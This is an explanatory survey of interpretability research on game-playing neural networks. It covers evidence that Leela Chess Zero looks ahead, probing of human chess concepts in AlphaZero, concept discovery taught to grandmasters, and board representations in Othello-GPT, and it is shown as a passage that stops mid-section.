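# Chess-playing neural networks as subjects for interpretability research, and the evidence that they look ahead

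## Why chess networks are studied, and how researchers look inside them

A chess-playing neural network takes a position as input and returns a probability for every legal move, usually with an estimate of who will win. It learns how to play through training rather than from rules written by programmers, and what it learns is stored as millions of numerical weights with no explanation of what they do. Interpretability researchers study the numbers a network computes on the way to its answer, and try to work out what information it holds at each stage and how it turns that information into an output. Most of this work is on language models, but a smaller part is on chess networks, usually that of Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source engine that volunteers modeled on DeepMind's AlphaZero.

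The main dispute is whether such a network, which has only a single pass through its layers and no search program, finds a good move by working out what will happen next or only by recognizing the kind of position on the board. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) reported that in some hard positions Leela represents, and relies on, later moves in the line it is about to play. They count each action by one side as a move (a ply, or half-move), so the 1st move is the one the network is about to choose, the 2nd is the opponent's reply, and the 3rd is the network's next move. The strength of their evidence depends on what chess allows researchers to check and what their tools can detect.

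### What chess lets researchers check

Chess gives researchers ground truth, meaning independently checkable answers, for testing claims about what a network's activations encode. An activation is a number, or a vector of numbers, that the network computes internally for a given input. If a researcher claims that certain activations in a chess network encode "a black bishop attacks this square", a few lines of code can determine whether that is true in any position, and the researcher can run them on a million positions overnight. Testing whether activations in a language model encode sarcasm is harder, because someone must first decide which sentences are sarcastic, and readers will disagree. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, writes that chess "offers what language cannot": an enumerable list of legal moves, and engines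 strong enough to give a reference answer in any position.

Some of this ground truth is more certain than the rest. Which piece stands on a square, whether a move is legal and whether a king is in check all follow from the rules. The best move is usually an engine's estimate, far better than any human's but certain only when the line ends in forced checkmate. Researchers avoid most of this uncertainty by choosing positions where the best move is better than the alternatives by a large margin. The free chess site Lichess publishes a database of puzzles that its software extracts from human games using computer analysis. In each puzzle, only one move preserves the advantage of the side to move. The database also records the principal variation, the best line of play for both sides from there on. Researchers therefore know both the right move and the moves that should follow, and can look for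 those later moves inside the network.

In an example puzzle from Jenner and colleagues, White moves a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn. White then moves a rook from d4 to h4, giving checkmate.

Chess also makes it easy to change an input by a small, known amount. Moving one piece still leaves an ordinary position, while changing one word in a sentence may alter its grammar, tone and meaning together. Researchers can also use an engine to see how moving the piece affects the best move. Litman changed positions in this way to study Maia-3, a network that imitates human players. He took positions in which a knight could attack the enemy king and queen at once, then moved the king to the nearest safe square. The same knight move still attacked the queen but no longer gave check, so any difference in how the network processed the move was due almost entirely to the check.

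Jenner and colleagues also point out that programmers have been writing chess engines by hand for decades, so researchers know in advance what reasoning in a chess network might look like. Nobody can write down an algorithm for most of what language models do. Leela is also a working engine, built to win games, whereas earlier studies of learned algorithms mostly used small networks that researchers had trained for the purpose, on tasks that a single simple algorithm could solve. Leela's network is about the size of the smallest GPT-2, small enough that the whole set of look-ahead experiments took about a day to run. Jenner and colleagues call chess a compromise between realism and practicality, which seems fair.

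The drawback is that chess is a closed world. Both players see the whole board, nothing depends on chance, the rules never change, and every game ends in one of three results. Chess also rewards calculating ahead, perhaps more than most tasks do. Jenner and colleagues list this among the limitations of their work and say that their results permit no immediate conclusions about language models. A finding in Leela can show that ordinary training produced a certain mechanism at least once, but not how often training does so elsewhere.

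### The search program and the network inside it

Traditional engines such as Stockfish get much of their strength from examining a very large number of positions. AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), examined about 80 thousand positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million and still beat it, because a neural network directed its search towards the most promising positions. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes the engine as two components. The first is the network, which produces a policy (a probability for each legal move) and a value (a prediction of the game's outcome). The second is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a separate program that repeatedly runs the network on positions that might arise and uses the results to revise its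 choice of move.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2026), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, set out how Leela's version works. The program grows a tree of positions. On every iteration it starts from the current position and walks down the tree, and at each position it follows the move $a$ with the highest score:

$$\text{score}_a = Q_a + c \cdot P_a \cdot \frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+n_a}$$

Here $Q_a$ is the average of all evaluations so far below that move, $P_a$ is the probability the policy gave it, $n_a$ is the number of times the search has tried it, $n$ is the sum of these counts over all moves in the position, and $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. An untried move with a policy probability of 60% gets twelve times the bonus of an untried move with 5%. A move's bonus shrinks as its visits accumulate, so the choice comes to depend mainly on $Q_a$. When the walk reaches a position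 not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once. The program then passes the result (probability of winning minus probability of losing) back up the path, flipping the sign at every move because what is good for one side is bad for the other. When the budget runs out, the engine plays the move with the most visits.

The visit counts are also used to train the network. During self-play, the program records the share of visits each move received, and training pushes the policy towards those shares. The value learns from the final result of the game. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) notes that the visit shares are available as soon as each position's search ends, while the result is available only when the game is over. The policy network is thus trained to reproduce, in one pass, a conclusion that the search reached after many passes, which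 matters a good deal for what the network might contain. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) say that search usually takes hundreds of network evaluations per position, and describe a loop in which the results of the network with search are repeatedly used to train the network without it.

T82, the version of Leela that most of the look-ahead research uses, was trained slightly differently. Jenner and colleagues explain that it learned from an earlier Leela network's searches rather than its own. The training target was much the same. Monroe and colleagues found in early experiments that networks ended up almost equally strong whether their training games came from convolutional networks (the older design) or newer ones. They infer that the teacher's strength matters far more than its architecture.

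If the bare network does look ahead, the ability may come from search compressed into its weights. The training target does not prove this, however, because the network could match the search's results without searching, by learning which features of a position tend to go with which results. Researchers switch MCTS off because it looks ahead by design. Without it, any calculation of future moves has to take place inside the network. The network is still a strong player without MCTS; a Lichess account that used only a Leela policy network reached ratings above 2600.

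### Heuristic, look-ahead and search

A heuristic is a rule that picks a move from features of the current position without working out what follows. For example, a network could learn to favour knight forks, in which a knight attacks two valuable pieces at once and usually wins one of them. It could do this by recognising only the arrangement of the pieces, without representing the later capture.

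Look-ahead means using a representation of later moves in a line to choose the current move. In the puzzle above, moving the knight to g6 sacrifices the knight, which looks bad in terms of material. The sacrifice is justified because the rook gives checkmate on h4 two moves later. A network is looking ahead if it chooses the knight move because it represents the rook move.

To search, the network would also have to follow several alternative lines and compare where they lead. For instance, it might follow a quieter first move as well, detect that Black then has time to defend, and rank the knight sacrifice higher for that reason. Jenner and colleagues claim that the network looks ahead along a single line, and state that they did not test whether it compares lines.

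Researchers can't tell from the move alone how the network chose it, so they have to examine its internal computations. All three procedures could produce the knight move to g6, and so could a fairly refined heuristic, such as a preference for sacrifices near a king when a rook is ready to join in. Jenner and colleagues cite earlier work that gives some reason to expect heuristics. It suggests that networks of this general type tend to add up the results of many shallow computations and improve their guess a little at each layer, which would suit a large stock of rules of thumb. No one claims that Leela looks ahead in every position. It could well mix look-ahead with heuristics, as human players do when they skip calculation in some quiet positions.

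### From board to move in T82

The network's full name, T82-768x15x24h, gives its dimensions. It uses vectors of 768 numbers and has 15 layers with 24 attention heads each. Jenner and colleagues count 109 million parameters, while Sandmann and colleagues count about 95 million for the same network. It is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. A language model splits text into tokens and keeps a vector for each one, while T82 keeps a vector for each of the 64 squares of the board.

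The encoding first describes each square with 112 numbers. Twelve record which piece, if any, stands there now (six types, two colours), and one flags a repeated position. Another 91 give the same information for the seven preceding positions, and the remaining eight cover castling rights, the side to move, the count towards the fifty-move draw and two constants left over from older designs. The encoding then adds 64 numbers, one for each square on the board, which are 1 if some piece could move there from the square being described, ignoring the current position. The network turns these 176 numbers into a vector of 768. The encoding also rotates the board to the mover's point of view and labels pieces as "own" and "opponent's", so the network doesn't have to learn that White and Black play by the same rules.

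The seven past positions complicate experiments that alter a board, because an altered board has no plausible history. Jenner and colleagues therefore trained T82 a little further, until it behaved the same with or without the history, and found that it played as well as before. Sandmann and colleagues mostly kept the original network and downloaded the game each puzzle came from.

From here on, every square has a running vector, its residual stream, to which each of the 15 layers adds its results. In each layer, attention heads first move information between squares. Each head computes a score for every pair of a receiving square (the "query") and a sending square (the "key"), then converts the scores into weights. The receiving square takes in a mixture of what the sending squares provide, in proportion to the weights. With 64 squares, each head computes 4,096 of these weights, and the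 360 heads together compute about 1.5 million. Researchers name a head by its layer and number, so L12H12 is head 12 in layer 12. Any square in T82 can receive information from any other, whereas in most language models a word can receive it only from earlier words. After the attention heads, a feed-forward step processes each square separately, but this step is unusually small in T82, and most of the interesting computation is the exchange of information between squares.

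The attention scores include a component called smolgen, which ordinary transformers lack. Lc0's *Transformer Progress* (2024), by the engine's developers, explains why they added it. Leela's older convolutional networks passed information only between neighbouring squares, so information about a piece on h8 needed at least seven steps to reach a1. Attention removes that limit, but how close two squares are in chess also depends on the piece and the position. For a bishop, opposite corners on a long diagonal are close together unless pawns block the way. Smolgen compresses the whole position into one small vector and generates from it an extra set of scores for every head, which the network adds to the usual ones. The developers estimate that this let a network play as if it were 50% larger.

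Monroe and colleagues studied a mechanism of the same design in Maia-3 and measured what the ordinary and extra scores each contribute to attention. The extra scores changed little from one position to another (a mean correlation of 0.77) but differed almost completely from square to square within a position. The ordinary scores showed the reverse pattern. In one example with a white rook on c1, the ordinary scores pick out important pieces anywhere on the board, the extra scores pick out squares a rook's move away, and their sum singles out a pinned black knight on c5. Smolgen makes it harder to explain why a head attends where it does. Jenner and colleagues do not address that question and take the attention pattern as given.

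Many of the patterns follow the moves of a particular piece, so researchers can check them against the rules of chess. The developers looked at attention maps from BT4, a later and larger Leela network, and found a head in layer 10 that seemed to pick out the opposing pieces able to reach a given square. In one position it gave weight to a black knight on d4 as though the knight could reach f6, which is not a legal knight move. The developers suspect that the head uses a shortcut. In their account, the vector for f6 carries the information that some black knight and some black bishop can reach the square, and the head then attends to any black knight or bishop a knight's, bishop's or rook's move away. The d4 knight is on a diagonal with f6, so the head would wrongly include it. This is a small, clear example of a heuristic inside one of these networks producing an error.

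After layer 15, the policy head scores the moves. It computes two new vectors for every square, one for the square as a source (where a piece starts) and one for it as a target (where a piece lands). A move's score, called its logit, is the product of the source vector of its starting square and the target vector of its landing square. Promotions need some extra computation. The head then removes illegal moves and converts the remaining scores into probabilities. The score for the knight move to g6 therefore depends directly on the final vectors of just two squares. This suggested to Jenner and colleagues that the network might also store information about future moves on the squares of those moves. The value head shares all 15 layers with the policy head and combines information from all 64 squares into probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss.

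### The instruments

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a given fact from a network's activations. They collect activations from many positions, label each with the fact, and test the probe on positions left out of its training data. High accuracy shows that a simple classifier can extract the fact from the activations, but not that the network uses it. The probe may also have learned to compute the fact itself, so researchers train the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights and compare the accuracies.

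Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information in an activation. The researcher runs the network on a puzzle, and again on a slightly altered board where the winning move no longer works. In a third run, on the original puzzle, the researcher replaces one activation (say, the vector for h4 after layer 10) with its value from the altered board and lets the rest of the computation proceed as normal. If the probability of the right move falls sharply, that activation carried information the network needed.

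The studies report such effects in log odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the move. A move at 50% has odds of 1 and log odds of 0. Lowering its log odds by 1.5 reduces the odds to $e^{-1.5}$, or about 0.22, which is a probability of 0.22/1.22, or 18%. The same reduction takes a move from 90% to 67%, and from 5% to about 1%. The scale suits the network because lowering a move's logit by 1.5, with the other logits unchanged, lowers its log odds by exactly 1.5, whatever the move's initial probability.

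The usefulness of patching depends heavily on the choice of altered board. If an added enemy pawn attacks g6, the knight move becomes bad for a reason that any crude rule would catch, so the experiment reveals nothing about look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues automated the choice by generating a few hundred candidates for each puzzle, adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving some other piece, and discarding illegal positions. They kept a candidate only if it pushed Leela's probability for the winning move below 10% and lowered a much weaker network's log odds for that move by no more than 0.2. They also dropped boards that made the mover's position clearly better, since the original move may become less likely there only because a stronger one has appeared. From the remaining boards, they chose the one that changed the weak network's output least. The method is meant to isolate whatever Leela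 computes that the weak network does not, which could be look-ahead or a better heuristic. Patching alone cannot determine what the information on a square is about, or detect anything the two boards have in common.

Ablation is a blunter method, in which the researcher sets an activation or an attention weight to zero and observes what changes. In the running example, the researcher could zero the weight in L12H12 through which g6 receives information from h4, then compare the damage with that from zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights. The result shows how much the output depends on that weight, but not what information passed through it. Zeroing can also put later layers into a state that never occurred in training, so some of the damage may be general disruption. Comparisons with other weights or squares help to separate this disruption from the effect of losing the information.

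The logit lens passes the activations of a middle layer through the output head, which gives the move the network would play if it stopped there. Most recent transformers don't rescale the residual stream between layers, but T82 does so after every step, and its output head is fitted to vectors that have been through all the rescaling. Sandmann and colleagues therefore set the contributions of the later layers to zero but keep their rescaling in place. The method relies on early and late layers encoding information in roughly the same way, and it misses anything a middle layer holds in a form the head cannot decode. An alternative is to train a translator for each layer, but translators learn to reproduce the final answer, so they would tend to hide cases where a middle layer's answer differs from it.

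All of these methods require researchers to start with a square, a head or a concept in mind, but sparse features can reveal concepts that nobody thought to probe for. A single number among the 768 in a square's vector seldom means anything by itself, so researchers train an auxiliary model to rewrite the vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list, then look at which positions activate each direction. The auxiliary model may be a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs the activations, or a transcoder, which reproduces what one part of the network does to them. Monroe and colleagues trained a transcoder on Maia-3 and found features for forks and pins that were most active on the squares involved. Some features were unclear from a list of positions until the researchers could see which square was active. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin,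 Jin and colleagues (2026) built sparse replacements for both the attention and the feed-forward steps of Leela. Because the auxiliary model only approximates the network, and a feature with a clear chess meaning may not affect the choice of move, Lin and colleagues combine their replacements with direct interventions on the network.

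## Human chess concepts inside AlphaZero

Researchers probed AlphaZero before they turned to Leela. AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, without human games, so if its activations encode king safety or pinned pieces, it developed those ideas, or something close to them, on its own. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* tests for 209 human concepts, layer by layer and over the course of training. The paper is by McGrath and colleagues, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik.

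### Probing for Stockfish's vocabulary

AlphaZero's network is an older, convolutional type with 20 blocks of layers. After each block, it holds 256 numbers for every square, or 16,384 for the whole board. McGrath and colleagues wanted to know which human concepts a simple formula could recover from those numbers.

The researchers took 93 of the concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess engine with a hand-written evaluation function. The function scores a position without searching by adding up terms such as material, mobility, king safety and threats. Each term is a ready-made definition of something chess players talk about. The researchers wrote the other 116 concepts as short programs. Many of these are yes-or-no questions, such as whether the player to move can capture the enemy queen, or whether the opponent threatens mate in one.

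For each concept, they computed its value $c_i$ in a large set of positions from human games and recorded the activations $z_i$ after a given block. They then looked for weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that predict one from the other. For a concept with a numerical value, the task is to minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(w\cdot z_i + b - c_i\right)^2 + \lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$$

The first term is the average squared error. The second penalises the total size of the weights, which drives most of them to zero, so the probe uses only a small fraction of the 16,384 numbers. This limits how much of a concept the probe itself can compute, because it can do little more than add up what is already there.

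Two controls check that the probe only reads out what the network has computed. For the first, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on the network's input instead of its activations. If a concept is just as easy to read from the input, the network has contributed nothing. For the second, they trained the probe on random targets to see how much of its apparent success came from fitting noise. Early checkpoints provide a further comparison, because a barely trained network still transforms the board in complicated ways but has learned almost nothing about chess.

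A what-when-where plot shows the results for each concept. One horizontal axis is the number of training steps, the other is the block, and the height of the surface is the probe's score on positions not used to train it. The plot shows when in training the concept became available and how far into the computation it emerges. A surface that is flat across the blocks, at the height of the input control, would mean that the network did nothing to make the concept easier for the probe to extract.

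For Stockfish's total score, the probes explain more than three quarters of the variation ($r^2 > 0.75$, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average and 1 is perfect). That is high for a formula that adds up a few activations from a network trained without Stockfish. The probes barely detect many concepts at the start of training, but detect them much better within the first few tens of thousands of the million training steps. Their accuracy also tends to improve from one block to the next, as one would expect if the network were computing the concepts from the raw board.

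Material is an exception to this pattern. After about 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's material score becomes harder to read from the later blocks. One plausible explanation is that these blocks prepare a move and an evaluation, and that by then the network has absorbed the plain piece count into a more refined estimate.

McGrath and colleagues found that in many of the positions where the probe missed Stockfish's total score by the most, one side could simply take a queen. Stockfish's evaluation function counts a queen as long as it is on the board, and relies on the search program to detect that it is about to be captured. AlphaZero's activations seem to account for the capture already. Together with the probes for captures and mate threats, this suggests that the network represents what could happen one move ahead.

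Detecting these concepts is a long way from planning. Whether a queen can be captured depends only on which pieces attack which squares, and a network can work that out from the current board with a fixed set of geometric rules. Mate in one is harder to detect because it also depends on the king's escape squares and the possible defences, but it is still a fact about the present position. These probes cannot distinguish a network that represents a particular future move from one that has learned to recognise hanging queens. They also don't test for moves that depend on an earlier move in the same line, which is the case that matters for look-ahead in the sense used for Leela.

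### The order in which AlphaZero learned

The probes show when information becomes readable but not how much weight AlphaZero gives it. McGrath and colleagues also tested how well human concepts predict the network's value output at each stage of training. They first used only the difference between the two sides' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. As training went on, the piece weights settled close to the values beginners learn, with a pawn worth 1, a knight or bishop about 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. When they used a broader set of concepts, material accounted for the value early in training, and mobility and king safety began to contribute later.

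Kramnik's comparison of games between successive checkpoints agrees with this. He judged that the network first acquired a sound grasp of material, then came to understand king safety in unbalanced positions, and later still learned which attacks were likely to succeed. This is one expert's opinion, and he knew which version was which, but it is based on AlphaZero's play and doesn't depend on linear probes. The abstract of the journal version also presents the probes and the study of opening play as separate lines of evidence.

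AlphaZero narrows its range of first moves as it trains, whereas human players widened theirs over time. For about the first 25,000 training steps, the policy spreads its probability roughly evenly over the 20 legal first moves. It then quickly comes to favor the two classical moves, which advance the king's pawn or the queen's pawn two squares. In the oldest recorded games, human players nearly always began with the king's pawn, and they took up a wider range of first moves over the centuries.

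In the Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest openings, AlphaZero came to favour the Berlin Defence early in training. Human grandmasters regarded it as a sideline until Kramnik used it to take the world title from Garry Kasparov in 2000. AlphaZero's training was still not much like the development of human chess theory. Human theory came from thousands of players with different teachers and fashions, many of whom chose an opening because their opponent would not expect it, while AlphaZero played only against itself. People and AlphaZero probably agree on good moves more because of the game itself than because they learn in similar ways.

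### Readable information need not be used

A probe could read king safety from block 10 with high accuracy even if AlphaZero does not use king safety to pick moves. The network might compute which squares each side attacks for another purpose. Stockfish's king-safety term is built largely from attacks on the squares around the king, so a linear probe could combine those attacks into a close approximation of the term, even if no later layer combines them that way.

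McGrath and colleagues themselves distinguish between representing a concept and using it, and their method cannot establish whether the network uses a concept. Comparison with the input provides some evidence. If a concept is much easier to read after ten blocks than from the board, the network has done computation that makes it easier to read, and training seldom produces such computation unless it is useful. Something related to the concept is therefore probably useful, though it may be a component of the concept or a close correlate. The value regressions provide more direct evidence of use because they concern the network's output, but they are also correlations. A network could produce evaluations that track king safety without computing any internal quantity that corresponds to it.

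Showing that a network uses a concept requires an intervention such as activation patching, and the probing study reports no interventions on AlphaZero's activations. The look-ahead experiments on Leela use patching, so they provide stronger evidence about mechanism, though they cover far fewer concepts.

A low probe score can also mislead. The network may ignore the concept, or it may encode it in a form that a sparse linear formula cannot extract. Probes are also limited to concepts that someone has defined. All 209 concepts came from human chess, so even perfect scores would not show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge they cover. When *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* was new, the person who shared it on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, was impressed but doubted that hand-coded concepts would carry over to less tidy domains.

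McGrath and colleagues made a first attempt at doing without a list. They used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of activations as the product of two smaller ones:

$$Z \approx \Omega F, \qquad \Omega \ge 0,\ F \ge 0$$

Each row of $Z$ holds the activations for one square in one position. The rows of $F$ are a small number of recurring patterns, and $\Omega$ records how strongly each pattern is present on each square. Since neither $F$ nor $\Omega$ may contain negative numbers, patterns cannot cancel each other out, which tends to make them easier to interpret. The researchers then coloured the squares of a board by the strength of a single pattern and tried to guess its meaning.

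In the first few blocks, some patterns seem to mark the squares that a player's pieces can reach along the diagonals, and these become more complete from one block to the next. Other patterns appear to track how many pieces can move to a square, and a few in later blocks seem to involve the moves likely to come next. Many others have no obvious meaning. These readings suggest that the network computes how pieces can move before it computes anything resembling Stockfish's broader terms, but they depend on people looking at coloured boards and finding descriptions that fit. The sparse features that researchers later extracted from Leela are a more developed way of interpreting a network's internal patterns.

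### Concepts that nobody had named

AlphaZero is stronger than any human player, so it presumably contains chess knowledge that humans lack, and a list of human concepts is the wrong tool for finding it. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) set out to extract such knowledge from AlphaZero and teach it to people. Several of them, including McGrath, had also worked on the probing study.

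They treat a concept as a direction in activation space, as a linear probe does, but they find it without labels. The material comes from MCTS. After a search, the tree contains the line AlphaZero prefers and other lines that it explored and rated lower. The researchers run the network on the successive positions of each line. Write $z_t^+$ for the activations at step $t$ of the preferred line and $z_t^-$ for those at the same step of a worse one. They then look for the sparsest vector $v$ that satisfies

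$$v\cdot z_t^+ > v\cdot z_t^- \qquad \text{for every step } t$$

Such a vector picks out something that is more strongly present throughout the good line than the bad one. It might correspond to control of a group of squares, or to an enemy piece being shut out of play. The method also works in reverse, when the point of the best line is to avoid something the worse lines allow. To test the method, Schut and colleagues applied the same kind of optimisation to concepts that already have names, and checked on held-out examples that the resulting vectors distinguished positions with the concept from positions without it.

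A vector that separates two lines of play in one position may reflect only an accident of that position, so most of the method consists of filtering out such vectors. The first filter tests whether the concept can be taught to another network. The researchers collect prototypes, which are positions where the concept is especially strong. They take an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero that seldom chooses the same moves as the final version in these positions, and train it to imitate the final version's policy on some of them. If the earlier checkpoint then agrees with the final version more often on prototypes it has not seen, the concept has carried over to new positions. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

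The second filter is for novelty. The researchers recorded activations for positions from AlphaZero's games and from human games, and extracted the main directions of variation in each set. A concept counts as novel if AlphaZero's directions reconstruct its vector better than the human ones do. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates survived both filters. "Novel" here means only that human games seldom lead the network into the relevant state, and a human may still have had the idea.

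Schut and colleagues also went further than the probing study in testing whether the network uses the concepts. They amplified a concept by adding its vector to the network's activations, then examined how this affected the network's choice of moves. This can show that a direction has some influence on the output, but it is weaker than showing that the network relies on the direction in ordinary play, because pushing activations far enough along almost any direction will change something. Ablation would be a more demanding test.

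The vectors come from lines of play several moves long, but they don't show that the network plans. MCTS generated the lines, and the researchers ran the network separately on each position along them, so each vector describes what good later positions have in common once they are on the board. For the network to be looking ahead, the activations for the *current* position would have to carry information about the later ones. The teaching experiment comes a little closer, because the student learns to pick the right first move in a single pass. But it could do so by learning which features of the current position make the move good, so the result fits a heuristic as well as it fits look-ahead. Both AlphaZero studies support the conclusion that the network evaluates positions with rich and partly human-like features, which a search program then uses.

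The forum post *Unsupervised Methods for Concept Discovery in AlphaZero* relates the contrast between better and worse lines to similar work on language models. It cites Collin Burns's argument that finding concepts without human labels should still work in systems whose knowledge exceeds that of the people studying them. The AlphaZero version also uses no concept labels, but it has an advantage that is hard to reproduce elsewhere, because the search identifies the better of two lines and does so very accurately in chess.

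### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

The final test was whether people could learn the concepts that had passed the filters. Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions according to the abstract of the journal version (Schut, Tomasev and colleagues, 2025). Each player first tried to solve prototype positions for several concepts without help, then studied positions for the same concepts together with AlphaZero's moves and the lines behind them, and finally tried new prototypes of those concepts. The concepts had no names or verbal explanations, so the grandmasters had to infer the common idea from examples.

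All four players scored between 6 and 42 percentage points higher in the last phase than in the first. This is encouraging, particularly because players at this level have already absorbed most of what books and engines can teach. But the range is wide, and each phase had so few positions that one more correct answer could account for the smallest gain.

Schut and colleagues describe no control group, which limits the result more than the number of players does. The grandmasters may have improved because they got used to the format, or because the last set of positions happened to suit them better. They may also have learned something general about AlphaZero's style. The correct answer was the move AlphaZero chose, so a player who noticed that it tends to play quiet moves, or gives less weight to material than people do, would score higher without having learned any particular concept.

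The journal version calls the study preliminary and a proof of concept, which is about right. A more convincing study would add a control group that spent the same length of time studying AlphaZero's moves in positions unrelated to the concepts, then took the same final test. If the players who studied the concept positions still scored higher, the concepts would be the most likely reason.

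## Models trained only on written game records

AlphaZero and Leela receive the board as input, but a language model trained only on written game records has to work out where the pieces are. It learns to predict the next move from the moves before it, without ever seeing the rules or a board. If it predicts legal moves in new games, it may have learned statistical patterns in the notation, or it may be reconstructing the position from the moves.

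*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) trained transformers on chess moves and used simple prompts to test whether the models kept track of the position. This tested only the models' outputs. Later researchers looked for a representation of the board in the activations, starting with Othello, which has simpler rules than chess but still far too many possible games to memorise.

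### Finding the board in Othello-GPT

Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves shows which squares are occupied but not the colour of the disc on each.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an 8-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. They trained another copy without the games that begin with C5, one of the four possible first moves. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02%, so memorising games can't explain the result.

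Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates above 20% at every layer, not much better than on an untrained network. Small nonlinear probes had an error rate of 1.7% after layer 7, compared with about 26% on the untrained network. The researchers concluded that the model represents the board in a nonlinear form.

A nonlinear probe leaves some doubt about whether the network represents the board, because the probe may have computed the board itself, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) removed most of this doubt in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* by labelling each disc "mine" or "theirs", relative to the player about to move. A linear probe on the same network reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels, compared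 with only about 75% for black and white.

The labels matter because of what a linear probe can compute. Let $m$ be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let $s$ be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. If black counts as 1 and white as −1, then

$$\text{colour} = m \times s$$

A linear probe computes only a weighted sum, so it can't form this product. If the network stores $m$ and $s$ separately, a linear probe will find $m$ but not colour. Storing $m$ is also useful because the same rules for legal moves then work for both players. Othello-GPT learned this relabelling, whereas Leela's programmers built a similar one into its input.

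A probe could still score high accuracy without tracking captures, since many discs keep the colour they had when placed. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-tested the released model against a baseline board on which no disc ever changes colour. The linear probe achieved 92% of the possible improvement over this baseline, so it reads the effects of captures as well as placements.

The re-test also found that the model made more errors after a pass, when one player has no legal move and the other moves again. Its top move was legal in 99.94% of positions overall, but in 98.67% of those after a pass. The move list doesn't mark passes. Nanda and colleagues had found attention heads that attend only to every second move in the list, which separates the two players' moves as long as nobody passes. After a pass, such heads would assign moves to the wrong player, which may explain some of the extra errors.

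### Changing one disc inside the model

The probes show that the board can be read from the model, and Li and colleagues edited this internal board to test whether the model uses it. In one example, they changed the disc on E6 from white to black. Suppose Black is to move, with a black disc on E5, a white disc on E6 and nothing on E7. Black can play E7 and trap the disc on E6. If E6 were black, that line would no longer make E7 legal. But if F6 held a white disc and G6 were empty, Black could now play G6, trapping F6 between G6 and E6. A model that relies on its internal board should therefore drop E7 from its predicted moves and add G6, even though the list of moves it was given hasn't changed.

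The researchers run the model on the unchanged list as far as layer 4 and take the vector for the latest move, from which the probe reads white on E6. They then adjust the vector $x$ in small steps until the probe reads black there:

$$x \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the probe's output is from the target board, and $\alpha$ is the step size. Training a probe uses the same kind of calculation but changes the probe's weights instead of the activations.

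The next layer partly undoes a single edit because it also draws on the vectors for earlier moves, which still carry information from the original game. The researchers therefore repeat the edit after each remaining layer, then look at the predicted moves.

An error is either an illegal move among the model's $N$ most likely moves or a legal move missing from them, where $N$ is the number of legal moves on the edited board. Over 1,000 test cases, the average fell from 2.68 errors without the edit to 0.12 with it. In another 1,000 cases, which used edited boards that legal play can never produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No training game can have reached such a board, so this is strong evidence that the model computes legal moves from the representation the probe reads.

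Nanda and colleagues got the same effect more simply, by adding the probe's "mine" or "theirs" vector for the square to the activations at each layer. This reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" vector instead erased a disc, with 0.02 errors.

The internal board doesn't account for every prediction. From about the middle of the game, the model often computes the correct legal moves before the layer where the probe first reads the whole board correctly. Few squares are empty by then and many of those are legal, so a simpler rule may be enough. Editing the internal board still worked in the second half of the game, reducing the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model has several mechanisms for predicting legal moves, including the internal board.

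### The objection that the model uses many local rules

In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), an interim report on the forum LessWrong, Jennifer Lin, Jack Schonbrun and colleagues conjectured that Othello-GPT works out the position by adding up many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. A person would instead replay the game one move at a time.

They traced one rule through the first two layers. If the latest move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the model shifts its reading of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule doesn't depend on who owned the discs on B4 and C4, so it sometimes fires when it shouldn't, and the model then takes more layers to reach the right owner. More generally, its reading of a square often switches back and forth from one layer to the next, as expected if it were adding up rules that are usually but not always correct.

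They found similar rules for how the model gets from the board to the legal moves. There are 1,036 patterns that can make a move legal, each a line of opposing discs with one of the mover's discs at the far end. Many neurons (single numbers inside a layer's feed-forward step) respond to a few patterns that make the same move legal. Such neurons in layers 4 to 6 cover 75.2% of the patterns with an F1 score above 0.99. The F1 score combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases detected), and a perfect score is 1.

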